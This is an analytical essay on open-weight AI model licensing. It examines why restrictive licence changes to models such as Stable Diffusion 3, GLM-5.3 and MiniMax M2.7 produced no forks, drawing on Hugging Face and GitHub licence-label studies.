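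Lack of time is not a convincing explanation. The developers of X.Org, OpenTofu and Valkey all acted within weeks, whereas by December 2026 M2.7 had been out for almost eight months and K3 for more than four. Training a model takes longer than copying a code repository, but developers could have formed an organisation, chosen a name and listed their backers before training finished.

Most of the companies that had to ask permission were also poor candidates to lead a fork. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have their own models and enough customers to negotiate with Moonshot. Smaller hosts could sell DeepSeek's models instead, or replace Flash-Next with the Apache-licensed Qwen3.8-27B. Companies that used K3 internally had no new obligations. M2.7's licence affected the widest range of businesses and prompted the only known proposal for a fork, but MiniMax relaxed its terms with the next release.

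GLM-5.2 would have been the easiest model to continue. Z.ai states on its GLM-5.3 page that both models use the same base model and that every improvement came from later training. Developers could therefore have started from the MIT-licensed GLM-5.2, with the most expensive work already done. They would still have needed good training tasks and a lot of computing, since the score on Terminal-Bench 3.0 rose from 4.6 for GLM-5.2 to 28.3 for GLM-5.3. Only hosting companies in corporate groups that earn more than $10 billion a year have a licensing reason to attempt this, and they could instead go through Z.ai's security review or offer GLM-5.3-Flash.

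## Image models and the use of older or permissive weights

High training costs may help explain why nobody forked a relicensed language model in 2026, but they are a much smaller obstacle for image models. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, whose licence caused the best-known dispute in the field, has 2 billion parameters, less than a thousandth as many as Kimi K3. It can run on consumer PCs and laptops, according to Stability AI's *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*. If a low cost were enough for a licence change to cause a fork, the change for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium should have caused one.

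Models like Stable Diffusion start from random noise and remove it in steps until they produce a picture that fits the prompt. Hobbyists usually adapt them with a LoRA, a small file of extra weights that teaches the model a particular character or style. A LoRA works only with the base model it was made for or closely related models. Many people share LoRAs and fine-tuned models on Civitai, a site that also generates images on its own servers.

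### Stable Diffusion 3

Stability AI released the first Stable Diffusion in 2022 and a larger model, SDXL, in July 2023. Both came with RAIL licences, which have behavioural restrictions but no commercial ones. 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* calls the earlier licences permissive, which is right only for commercial use.

Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, released on 12 June 2024, had different terms and was free only for non-commercial use. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium now available as open source* (2024) reported that commercial users needed a Creator licence, which started at $20 a month and was open only to companies with less than $1 million in revenue, less than $1 million in investment and fewer than a million monthly users. Bigger companies had to negotiate an Enterprise licence. The Creator licence also allowed only 6,000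 images a month, a limit that a service with 200 customers would reach if each made one image a day.

People complained about the model's images as well as its licence. It often generated mangled hands and distorted bodies, which many users blamed on Stability's filtering of sexual images from the training data. Stability had filtered out such images, but 404 Media could not establish that this caused the problem.

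On 17 June Civitai's founder, Justin Maier, announced a temporary ban on Stable Diffusion 3, on models built from it and on models trained on its images. He gave the licence as the reason, though he also criticised how the model drew anatomy. He thought the licence gave Stability "too much power" over fine-tuned models and over any model with Stable Diffusion 3 images in its training data. Stability's chief executive had left in March and the company needed money, so Maier feared that a new owner might demand fees or make people take their models down. Kent Keirsey, who founded the image-generation company Invoke, objected that people who fine-tuned the model would not own the result.

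Stability AI replaced the licence on 5 July, 18 days after the ban. Its *License Update* made commercial use free for anyone with yearly revenue of up to $1 million and removed the limit on images. Stability also promised never to ask users who kept to the licence to delete their images or fine-tuned models. It addressed the model's quality separately, admitting that the model handled some body poses badly and saying it would release a better version within weeks.

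Civitai must have lifted its ban at some point, because in July 2025 it withdrew Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and other models from its generator for a different reason.

### Licence, quality and habit

The sixth version of Pony Diffusion, a model for drawing characters, was a heavily fine-tuned SDXL, and its developer had hoped to build the seventh on Stable Diffusion 3. In *Towards Pony Diffusion V7... I mean V6.9!*, written on the day Stable Diffusion 3 was released, the developer objected to the image limit, the unclear commercial terms and Stability's failure to answer a request for an Enterprise licence, but had no complaint about the pictures. Pony was free to download, but the developer's company, PurpleSmartAI, paid for training partly by working with hosting services. The developer therefore put off the seventh version and planned an improved version on SDXL, to be called V6.9.

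Stability had revised its terms by the developer's next update, *Towards Pony Diffusion V7, going with the flow*, which called the licence "slightly improved" but the model "underwhelming, especially compared to the competition". So the licence kept Pony off Stable Diffusion 3 in June, but after July the main obstacle was the quality of Stability's model.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 came out in October 2024 under the revised licence, and its pictures were much better. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) reproduces a September 2025 ranking based on users' votes on images from different models. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored 1,030, and FLUX.1 dev, a very popular model from another company, scored 1,044. By the usual formula for such scores, voters would prefer FLUX.1 dev only about 52% of the time.

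Still, few people built on the new model. In July 2025 Civitai counted 563 LoRAs, merged models and other derivatives across all of Stability's recent models, and said they had "seen very limited use". FLUX had come out two months before Stable Diffusion 3.5, and many hobbyists had presumably settled on it by then. Distrust of Stability may also have outlasted the licence terms that caused it. Ease of fine-tuning, which the votes don't measure, may have mattered too.

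Many users stayed on much older versions. In April 2025, *What Lurks Within?* found that Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, was still the most common base for LoRAs on Civitai. The next month, *Deepfakes on Demand* reported more than 3 million monthly downloads of version 1.5 on Hugging Face, compared with 1.1 million for FLUX.1 dev.

Most of this huge apparent freeze can't have been a response to the 2024 licence, because people still using version 1.5 had already passed up SDXL, which had much the same terms. They had other reasons to stay with the old model, which runs on less powerful hardware and has an enormous collection of LoRAs that don't work with newer models.

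Figures from 2026 conflict. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) identified the base of 22,135 image models, and 79% of them used one of three families: Illustrious (7,917), Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 (4,812) or Pony (4,779). Illustrious and Pony both derive from SDXL. The study covers only models advertised for uses that hosting sites restrict, most of them sexual, and it counts copies on different sites separately. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) examined 63,288 LoRAs of all kinds on one large platform and found that 68.7% were for FLUX models and 18.5% for SDXL and its descendants. Old weights remain in wide use, but their share depends heavily on the site and on the kind of images people want to make.

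Pony's sixth version is the closest thing to a successful fork of a Stability model. It had its own developer, other people made LoRAs for it, and by June 2024 it and its derivatives had overtaken the base SDXL models on Civitai in both downloads and images generated. All of this happened before Stability tightened its terms, so the new terms did not cause it. Hobbyists continued from old weights because it was cheap and gave them pictures they wanted.

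### The Open Model Initiative

The dispute did produce an organisation, the Open Model Initiative. Maier, Keirsey and the creator of ComfyUI, a popular program for running image models, announced it in late June 2024, and it joined the Linux Foundation that August. The Linux Foundation (2024) said the initiative's founders were responding to licensing decisions that kept businesses from adopting models. The initiative would train models under "irrevocable open licenses without deletion clauses or recurring costs".

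The initiative resembled the X.Org Foundation in some ways. Its founders controlled a major distribution site and widely used software, and they had a neutral host organisation within two months. But they planned to train new models instead of continuing SDXL, which meant starting with the most expensive part of the work. Huang, who chairs the initiative's technical committee, later described a second phase of contests in fast training, published training recipes and shared benchmarks. His account of the initiative's progress does not include a finished image model.

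The need for such a model soon became less urgent. Several of the researchers who had created Stable Diffusion left Stability and founded Black Forest Labs, which released the FLUX.1 models in August 2024. Unlike X.Org's developers, who had taken XFree86's code with them, the FLUX team trained a new model, and users unhappy with Stability could switch to it.

### Chroma and Pony Diffusion V7

Black Forest Labs published the weights of two FLUX.1 models, each with 12 billion parameters, and sold access to a third without releasing its weights. *Out of the Black Forest* describes FLUX.1 dev as a distillation of the closed model, meaning that it was trained to imitate that model's output, and notes that the dev weights are for non-commercial use. FLUX.1 schnell needs fewer steps to make a picture and is licensed under Apache 2.0.

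A developer known as lodestones built Chroma, a new base model, from schnell. *Chroma* promises "no corporate gatekeeping" and full permission to use, change and build on the model. The other main aim was to make the model "fully uncensored" by restoring anatomy that FLUX had not learned to draw, which was a complaint about FLUX's training rather than its licence.

The developer first made the model smaller. FLUX used 3.3 billion parameters mainly to track how much noise was left to remove, which a single number between 0 and 1 can express. Replacing them with 250 million parameters took a day on one consumer graphics card and left a model of 8.9 billion. An early appeal for donations reported more than 6,000 hours of training on Nvidia H100 GPUs, and the developer's final release note, reposted as *Chroma*, puts the total at about 105,000. At $2 an hour, that would cost $210,000, a little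 more than the computing for AI Singapore's 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. In *Chroma1-Base*, the developer, lodestones, credits an anonymous donor with paying for the main training run and the data. Chroma therefore needed one donor rather than a coalition of companies, though a volunteer without such a donor might have had to stop early.

Pony's developer instead based V7 on AuraFlow, a model from a small team at the hosting company fal. The developer liked how well AuraFlow followed prompts and said its Apache 2.0 licence "aligns with our goals for monetization". FLUX was the second choice, because only its schnell version had a suitable licence and nobody had fine-tuned a distilled model on the scale Pony needed.

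| | Chroma | Pony Diffusion V7 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | FLUX.1 schnell, Apache 2.0 | AuraFlow, Apache 2.0 |
| Parameters | 8.9 billion | About 6.8 billion |
| Training images | 5 million, chosen from 20 million | About 10 million, chosen from over 30 million |
| Computing | About 105,000 H100 hours | Not stated on the model card |
| Licence of the result | Apache 2.0 | Custom, with commercial restrictions |
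| Signs of uptake | 43,404 downloads of the base model in a month (August 2026) | On Civitai's generator and in the developer's own app at launch |

Chroma found a modest following. Its monthly downloads in August 2026 were about 4% of what FLUX.1 dev had in May 2025, though this excludes Chroma's other versions and copies on other sites. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* lists Chroma, SDXL and FLUX.1 among the models that Civitai's training tool supports.

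V7 had more problems. Development took about 18 months, and in *Long path to V7 and beyond* the developer apologised for the delay and described several weaknesses. Some words in a prompt forced a style that the user couldn't override. "Portrait", for instance, tended to produce a photograph whatever else the user asked for. The developer's own app for creating characters used V7 alongside V6 and Chroma. Counts of Pony-based models in 2026 are of little use for judging V7, because Wang and colleagues class Pony with the SDXL families, and only the older version belongs to those families.

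The developer still thought AuraFlow had been the right choice, because Chroma had shown that training on a distilled model took engineering skills PurpleSmartAI did not have at the time. AuraFlow's permissive licence had led the project to a base model with fewer tools and less community support than FLUX, and the result suffered partly for reasons unrelated to the licence.

PurpleSmartAI also added its own restrictions to V7, which AuraFlow's licence allowed. According to the licence summary in *Pony V7*, hosting services, professional video producers and companies with more than $1 million in revenue need permission for commercial use. PurpleSmartAI had avoided Stability's revenue threshold but adopted one at the same level, though it promised to use Apache 2.0 for its next generation of models.

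Neither Chroma nor Pony V7 is a fork that followed a licence change. Chroma could count as a fork of schnell, since it has a separate developer and offers other people a replacement base model, but schnell's licence had not changed. Chroma's developer chose the more permissive of two models released together. Pony V7 switched from Stability's models to a different lineage, partly because of Stability's licence.

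Pony's change of plan also shows how alternatives can prevent a fork. In June 2024 the developer intended to keep improving the old SDXL weights because Stable Diffusion 3's terms were unacceptable. SDXL remained the leading candidate for V7 until AuraFlow and FLUX appeared. If they had come out a year later, Pony might well have become the community's fork of SDXL in response to the new licence.

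### The popularity of FLUX.1 dev

FLUX.1 dev attracted more developers than schnell despite schnell's permissive licence, which suggests that a permissive licence was not what most developers wanted. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) counted 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that dev had more direct derivatives than any other model, including every language model.

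Dev and schnell are useful to compare because they have the same developer, size and release date, but they differ in quality as well as licence. Dev scored 44 points higher than schnell in the 2025 ranking, so voters would prefer its pictures about 56% of the time. Schnell's training for speed may also make it harder to fine-tune. Dev's advantages evidently mattered more to most people than permission to sell the results.

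Most people who make a LoRA of a favourite character don't run a business, so a non-commercial licence doesn't hinder them. A count of derivatives treats each of them the same as a company with a million customers. FLUX.1 dev's popularity is therefore strong evidence that commercial restrictions don't deter hobbyists, but weak evidence about whether they deter firms. A count of direct derivatives also understates SDXL's influence, because it credits LoRAs for Pony and Illustrious to those models, which are themselves derived from SDXL.

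Civitai banned Stable Diffusion 3, which a small company could use commercially for $20 a month, yet it hosts many LoRAs for FLUX, whose most popular version came with non-commercial terms. Commercial restrictions alone therefore can't explain the ban. Maier's statement points to two other reasons. The licence might cover models trained on Stable Diffusion 3's images, and it was unclear who would own Stability a year later.

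### Behavioural and commercial restrictions as causes of exit

People built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL even though both had behavioural restrictions from the start. Pony's developer objected strongly to Stable Diffusion 3's commercial terms but called Stability's rules on acceptable use "reasonable and welcome". The developer worried only that Stability might enforce the rules arbitrarily to control what kinds of model people made.

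The restrictions in the older licences caused users little trouble. They ban harassment and the exploitation of children, for example, but not ordinary adult images, which were among the most popular uses. Users could also ignore the restrictions at little risk, as no developer had sued over such terms by 2024. Civitai, Invoke and PurpleSmartAI, the companies that objected publicly in 2024, all had a commercial stake in image generation and were too visible to ignore a licence safely. They objected mainly to fees and control over derivative models.

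A year later, Stability unilaterally tightened a behavioural restriction. Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in force from 31 July, prohibits content relating to sexual acts, even between consenting adults. It covers non-commercial use and weights that people run on their own computers. The new ban therefore applied to people who had downloaded Stable Diffusion 3.5 in October 2024. Maier had feared in 2024 that Stability would use its rights over released models against users within about a year, although he expected demands for money or deletion.

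This time a host did withdraw models because of a behavioural restriction. In *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025), Civitai announced that it would take Stability's recent models out of its generator and remove explicit images made with them, while leaving the derivatives available for download. Civitai presented this as compliance rather than protest, and it lost little, since the decision affected fewer than 6,000 images. The new policy did not apply to SDXL or Stable Diffusion 1.5, so people who wanted to make such images had another reason to stay on the older models. A ban on the same content in SDXL would have been a much better test of whether behavioural restrictions drive people away.

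## Licence data from Hugging Face and GitHub

Most people who use open-weight models never complain about a licence publicly or negotiate one with a developer. Their behaviour is visible only in aggregate, in the licence labels on the models they publish and in the code of programs that load models. Several research groups have counted hundreds of thousands of these. The counts show how often people's labels differ from the terms of the models they build on, but not how people reacted when a particular developer tightened its terms, because each licence comparison was made at a single point in time.

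### Licence changes between parents and derivatives

Anyone who uploads a model to Hugging Face can pick a licence label and name the model it was derived from. Laufer and colleagues used this information to build family trees of models, then compared the licence labels in 320,065 parent-child pairs. The labels differed in 15% of pairs, or about 48,000.

The researchers wanted to know whether the changes had a direction. They say that two licences show a "drift" if changes from the first to the second outnumber changes the other way. They found 140 drifts among the 20 most common licences, and searched for the single order of licences that agreed best with them. An invented example with 170 changes shows how this works:

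| Parent's licence | Child has Gemma | Child has MIT | Child has GPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | – | 90 | 15 |
| MIT | 10 | – | 30 |
| GPL | 5 | 20 | – |

Changes from Gemma to MIT outnumber the reverse by 90 to 10, so there is a drift from Gemma to MIT. There are also drifts from MIT to GPL and from Gemma to GPL. The order Gemma, MIT, GPL agrees with all three drifts and with 135 of the 170 changes (79%). The order MIT, Gemma, GPL agrees with only two drifts and 55 changes. If more changes had gone from GPL to Gemma than the reverse, the drifts would have formed a loop, and no order could have agreed with all three.

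The best order for the real data matched 132 of the 140 drifts and 84% of the changes. Laufer and colleagues reason that if people changed licences at random, no order would match much more than half.

The calculation does not use the licences' terms, so the claim that they become more permissive is an interpretation of the resulting order. Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 come first, followed by two RAIL licences for image models and a non-commercial Creative Commons licence. MIT is ninth and Apache 2.0 thirteenth. The order runs broadly from restrictive to permissive, but MIT comes before Llama 3.3, and two licences that restrict use, another non-commercial one and a general OpenRAIL licence, come after Apache 2.0.

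Changing the licence label on a derivative model breaches the original licence only in some cases. A developer can lawfully publish a derivative of an MIT model under the GPL or for non-commercial use only, but a derivative of an older Gemma model has to keep Google's use restrictions. Laufer and colleagues found that when derivatives of Gemma models changed licence, they most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which includes those restrictions.

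*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* gives a rough estimate of how common such conflicts are. It traced sequences of licences from parent models to later descendants and found a conflict in 34.8% of the patterns, most often a non-commercial model with a descendant that allowed commercial use. More than half of the licence fields in its data were empty. When the researchers predicted the missing labels from the models' technical files and tags, the share of conflicts rose only to 36.8%. The second figure describes likely licensing habits rather than actual licences, because a predicted label doesn't give anyone permission.

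### Models inside GitHub projects

Most developers who use a model never publish a derivative. They write a program that loads it. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced models into such programs in four steps:

1. They chose 9,112 Hugging Face models with more than 20 "likes".
2. They searched GitHub for Python files that contained a model's full name, such as "microsoft/codebert-base", and found about 1.16 million.
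3. They analysed the structure of each file and looked for any of 11,000 known ways of loading a model, which ruled out names that appeared only in comments. They report 136,375 repositories that used 6,999 different models.
4. They ran ScanCode, a program that recognises licence texts, on the licence and notice files in each repository.

They then sorted the licences into categories and compared each model's category with that of the repository. "Retention" is the share of links from one category of model that lead to a repository in the same category. For models with AI-specific licences, retention was 0.4%, or about four links in every 1,000.

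| Category of the model's licence | Retention in GitHub repositories |
|---|---|
| Permissive | 91.9% |
| Copyleft | 25.3% |
| Non-commercial | 6.7% |
| Share-alike (weaker copyleft) | 1.7% |
| AI-specific | 0.4% |

Jewitt and colleagues also checked each pair of licences against a compatibility table. Of 362,424 links with known licences, they classed 128,568, or 35.5%, as violations. In 85% of these, a project with a permissive licence used a model with an AI-specific one.

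Jewitt and colleagues call this "systemic non-compliance", which goes too far. A program that loads a model by name usually doesn't contain the weights, which each user's computer downloads from Hugging Face when the program runs. The MIT licence on such a project covers the code its developer wrote, not Llama. Jewitt and colleagues accept that an application's code can carry a different licence if the model's terms are included. A developer who distributes no weights will often have no duty to include those terms. Developers who put the weights in the repository must follow the model's rules on redistribution, but the 35.5% figure doesn't separate them from the rest.

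A side result of the same study supports this objection. Among repositories that call proprietary AI services, 81.5% also had permissive licences. Permissive licences are the usual choice for code on GitHub, whatever the code connects to, so this figure is not evidence that the developers were trying to put a closed model under MIT.

The violation rate also depends heavily on the compatibility table. For the same stage, it was 3.2% with the European Union's table and 1.1% with one from an earlier study. Jewitt and colleagues argue that those tables miss real conflicts because they were designed for ordinary software and don't account for AI-specific terms. That criticism is fair, but it means the headline figure comes mostly from one disputed rule. Without the links from AI-specific to permissive licences, their rate would be 5.3%.

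The 0.4% figure still suggests that developers hardly ever mention a model's special terms in their own projects. A company that builds a product on an MIT-licensed program from GitHub may never learn that the model the program loads is for non-commercial use only, and so may ignore the licence without meaning to.

### Missing licence texts and notices

People also neglect the conditions of permissive licences. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked datasets, models and applications labelled as MIT, Apache 2.0 or the similar BSD-3-Clause for the full licence text and a notice naming the copyright holder.

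| Type of project | Number checked | Has licence text | Has copyright notice | Has both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Large organisations did no better. Of 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most-followed organisations on Hugging Face, only seven included the licence text and named a copyright holder. Google's BERT, one of the best-known language models, included the licence text but named no copyright holder. The repository for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that helps search engines compare sentences, was labelled Apache 2.0 but had no licence text. That model had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, according to news.baeke.info (2026).

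The difference between models and applications probably comes from the two websites' conventions. GitHub users expect a file called LICENSE in a project's top-level folder. On Hugging Face, the uploader enters a licence label in the header of the model's description, and the site displays it. Hugging Face's policy asks for a licence file as well, but the site doesn't enforce this.

Jewitt and colleagues warn that a missing licence text could leave users without valid permission. The risk seems small when the model's owner chose the label, since a company that selected "MIT" would struggle to persuade a court that it had permitted nothing. The risk is greater when someone else uploaded the model and guessed the licence.

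The audit also found 2,104 links between a properly documented model and an application, and the application reproduced the model's copyright notice in 121 of them (5.75%). Many of these applications probably had no duty to do so, because they only loaded the model by name. Still, developers who rely on a credit clause can expect few people to print the credit unprompted. Dawes made the same complaint about XFree86's notices in 2004.

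### Licences of the most used models

Permissive licences are the most common among popular models. Of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026, Chae and colleagues counted 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. Another 75 had no explicit licence. Even models with permissive licences may have conditions that users don't see. Alibaba, for example, publishes a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the model pages nor the licences refer to it, so most Qwen users have presumably never heard of it.

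Counting each model once gives a rarely used model the same weight as a very popular one. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) weights licences by downloads instead. It uses Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025, and counts at most one download per user per day to limit the effect of automated systems. Paid annotators examined 2,875 models that had been among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week. These models accounted for about half of all downloads.

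In 2025, models with what the study calls open-use licences accounted for 55.1% of those downloads. Models with an acceptable-use policy accounted for 9.7%, and those with attribution licences for 3.0%. Models with no documented licence accounted for 31.2%, up from 17.3% in the period to 2022.

The study's table doesn't support its claim that open-use licences are in steep decline, or the claim in a caption that licences with acceptable-use policies have mainly replaced them. The share of open-use licences in 2025 was only about a tenth lower than before, and the share with acceptable-use policies had fallen from 14.5% in 2023. The clearest growth was in models with no documented licence. Almost a third of downloads were from that group, which would be unlikely if people cared much about licence terms.

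Permissive licences were still normal for larger new models in the summer of 2026. 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026) reports Hugging Face's finding that more than 80% of Chinese models above 20 billion parameters had fairly permissive licences. That report came out shortly before Alibaba and Z.ai published the restrictive licences for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3.

### Whether users have moved to permissive families

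Users appear to have left restrictive licences in large numbers. Lambert and Brand found that Qwen, most of whose models are under Apache 2.0, overtook Llama in total downloads in September 2025. By March 2026, Qwen had 942 million downloads and Llama had 476 million. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44% to 11%.

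The gap has since widened. According to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам*, Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026 by mid-August. Fortune (2026) reports Hugging Face counts of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, and Alibaba's own figure of more than 3 billion for Qwen. Developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year, according to Hugging Face's August report, as quoted by Constellation Research.

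It is hard to credit the licence for the move to Qwen, given what developers did earlier. Mistral, a French company, had 57% of new derivatives in December 2023, thanks to two models under Apache 2.0. Developers then moved to Llama, whose licence was more restrictive, and only later to Qwen. If permissive terms had been their main concern, they would not have moved to Llama. Lambert and Brand even list Llama 3's "permissive license" among the reasons for its success, presumably because its user threshold affected so few companies.

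Each change of leader also followed the release of better or more varied models. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* names quality as the main reason for the adoption of Chinese models and treats licences as one of several "second order issues". According to news.baeke.info's summary, Hugging Face's August report attributes Qwen's lead to frequent releases, a wide range of sizes and the Apache licence. Neither explanation includes a way to separate the licence's effect from that of the other factors.

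The Qwen2.5 family offers a slightly better comparison, because Alibaba released most of its sizes under Apache 2.0 in September 2024 but limited the 3-billion-parameter model to non-commercial use. Lambert and Brand counted 89 million downloads of the chat version of that model by May 2026, compared with 175 million for the next size down (1.5 billion parameters) and 134 million for the next size up (7 billion). This dip is consistent with the licence putting people off, but the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had only 43 million downloads under Apache 2.0, so popularity doesn't follow size in any simple way. The 3-billion-parameter model was also downloaded a lot despite the ban on commercial use.

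None of these studies separates the effect of a licence from that of model quality. The cleanest test would use a model whose licence changed while its weights stayed the same, as happened to Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in July 2024. Longpre and colleagues have released weekly download histories that cover that month, so somebody could compare the model's downloads before and after the change with those of similar models.

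### Defiance or carelessness

Laufer and colleagues infer from their ordering that the pull towards openness is stronger than developers' fear of legal action. On this reading, people know the terms and drop them because they expect no consequences. That would be reasonable, since model developers have seldom enforced their licences in court.

The other possibility is that people never read the terms and choose labels without much thought. Someone who fine-tunes a Gemma model and labels it MIT out of habit makes the same change as someone who wants to escape Google's restrictions. The general direction of the changes can't distinguish habit from intent, because careless people also tend to choose the most familiar licences, which are permissive.

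Three other findings also suggest carelessness. Many developers leave the licence field empty, which doesn't release a model from its parent's terms. Most also omit the text of permissive licences. Including it is free and takes a minute, and hardly anybody objects to it on principle, so leaving it out can't be a calculated risk. Finally, about 30% of derivative models in Laufer and colleagues' data have descriptions containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Some training software also fills in the parent's licence when it can find one, so even a correct label doesn't show that anyone read the terms.

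Carelessness therefore probably explains most of what the public data show. But these data come largely from hobbyists, students and researchers, who gain little by evading a commercial restriction. A company has much more to gain by running a model licensed only for non-commercial use inside a private product, and doing so leaves no trace on GitHub or Hugging Face. Deliberate breaches may be common among such companies without affecting these counts.

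Both kinds of user weaken the case for a fork. Careless users won't notice that a new release has stricter terms, so they will download it as usual and see little reason to switch to a fork that advertises a freer licence. Users who knowingly break the terms understand what the fork offers, but they already have the newer model for free. The main thing a fork could add is legal safety, which they have shown they don't value enough to change models.

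In a wave of lawsuits, deliberate violators would start looking for a lawful option at once, while careless users would react only after a letter from a lawyer or a question from a customer. Many in either group could switch to a model under Apache 2.0, so more enforcement would probably cause more departures, but not necessarily more forks.

Mislabelled derivatives further reduce the demand for forks. A user who wants Gemma without Google's restrictions can find a fine-tuned copy labelled Apache. The restrictions still apply, because the uploader had no right to remove them, but the label may satisfy a user who only glances at the page.

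The remaining users, such as large hosts and companies whose customers inspect their software, can't easily ignore a licence. They are few compared with the 109,214 links in which a permissively licensed project used a model with an AI-specific licence, but they are the ones with a reason to pay for a fork. Counts of public repositories are of very little use in predicting what they will do.

### Who checks licences now

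In 2004 a few distributors checked XFree86's new licence on behalf of most Linux users, so even careless users ended up on the fork.

One organisation could check the licences of the most popular models without much work, because the 200 most-downloaded models, about 0.01% of the total, account for 49.6% of downloads (Hugging Face, 2026). But no organisation does this for models as Debian did for software.

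Hugging Face has the necessary reach, but it lets uploaders choose the licence, and Laufer and colleagues found 162 licence types on the site. Developers can require users to accept conditions or share their details before downloading a model. In 2025, models with such requirements received 3.6% of the downloads that Longpre and colleagues examined. This process shows users the terms, but Hugging Face doesn't judge whether those terms are acceptable.

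The groups that compress or convert models to run on ordinary computers may be the nearest equivalent to a Linux distributor's packagers. Three of them, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for more than 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. Their users depend on them to choose which models to convert, much as Linux users depended on distributors. If these groups refused a model because of its licence, many people would never try it. So far there is little sign that they select models by licence.

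Hosting companies do read licences, as Ollama did with MiniMax M2.7 and Civitai with Stable Diffusion 3, but they mainly check whether they may sell access to a model and don't necessarily check whether each customer may use it for a particular purpose. Customers who dislike a host's decision can go to another host or download the weights themselves, so one host's refusal has less effect than Red Hat's did.

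Company lawyers each decide separately whether their own employer can accept a licence. They may be stricter than Debian was, but they seldom publish their decisions. A hundred companies could reject the same licence without knowing about one another, and would then have no opportunity to organise a fork together.

Software could take over some of this work. LicenseRec, a prototype built by Jewitt and colleagues, detects licence conflicts and suggests a compatible licence. It found one for 86.4% of the conflicts in applications. If many companies adopted the same tool, whoever maintained its compatibility table would have some of the influence that distributors had in 2004. For now, the tables differ too much for that. More than a third of the links in the 2025 study conflict under LicenseRec's table, compared with about one in thirty under the European Union's.
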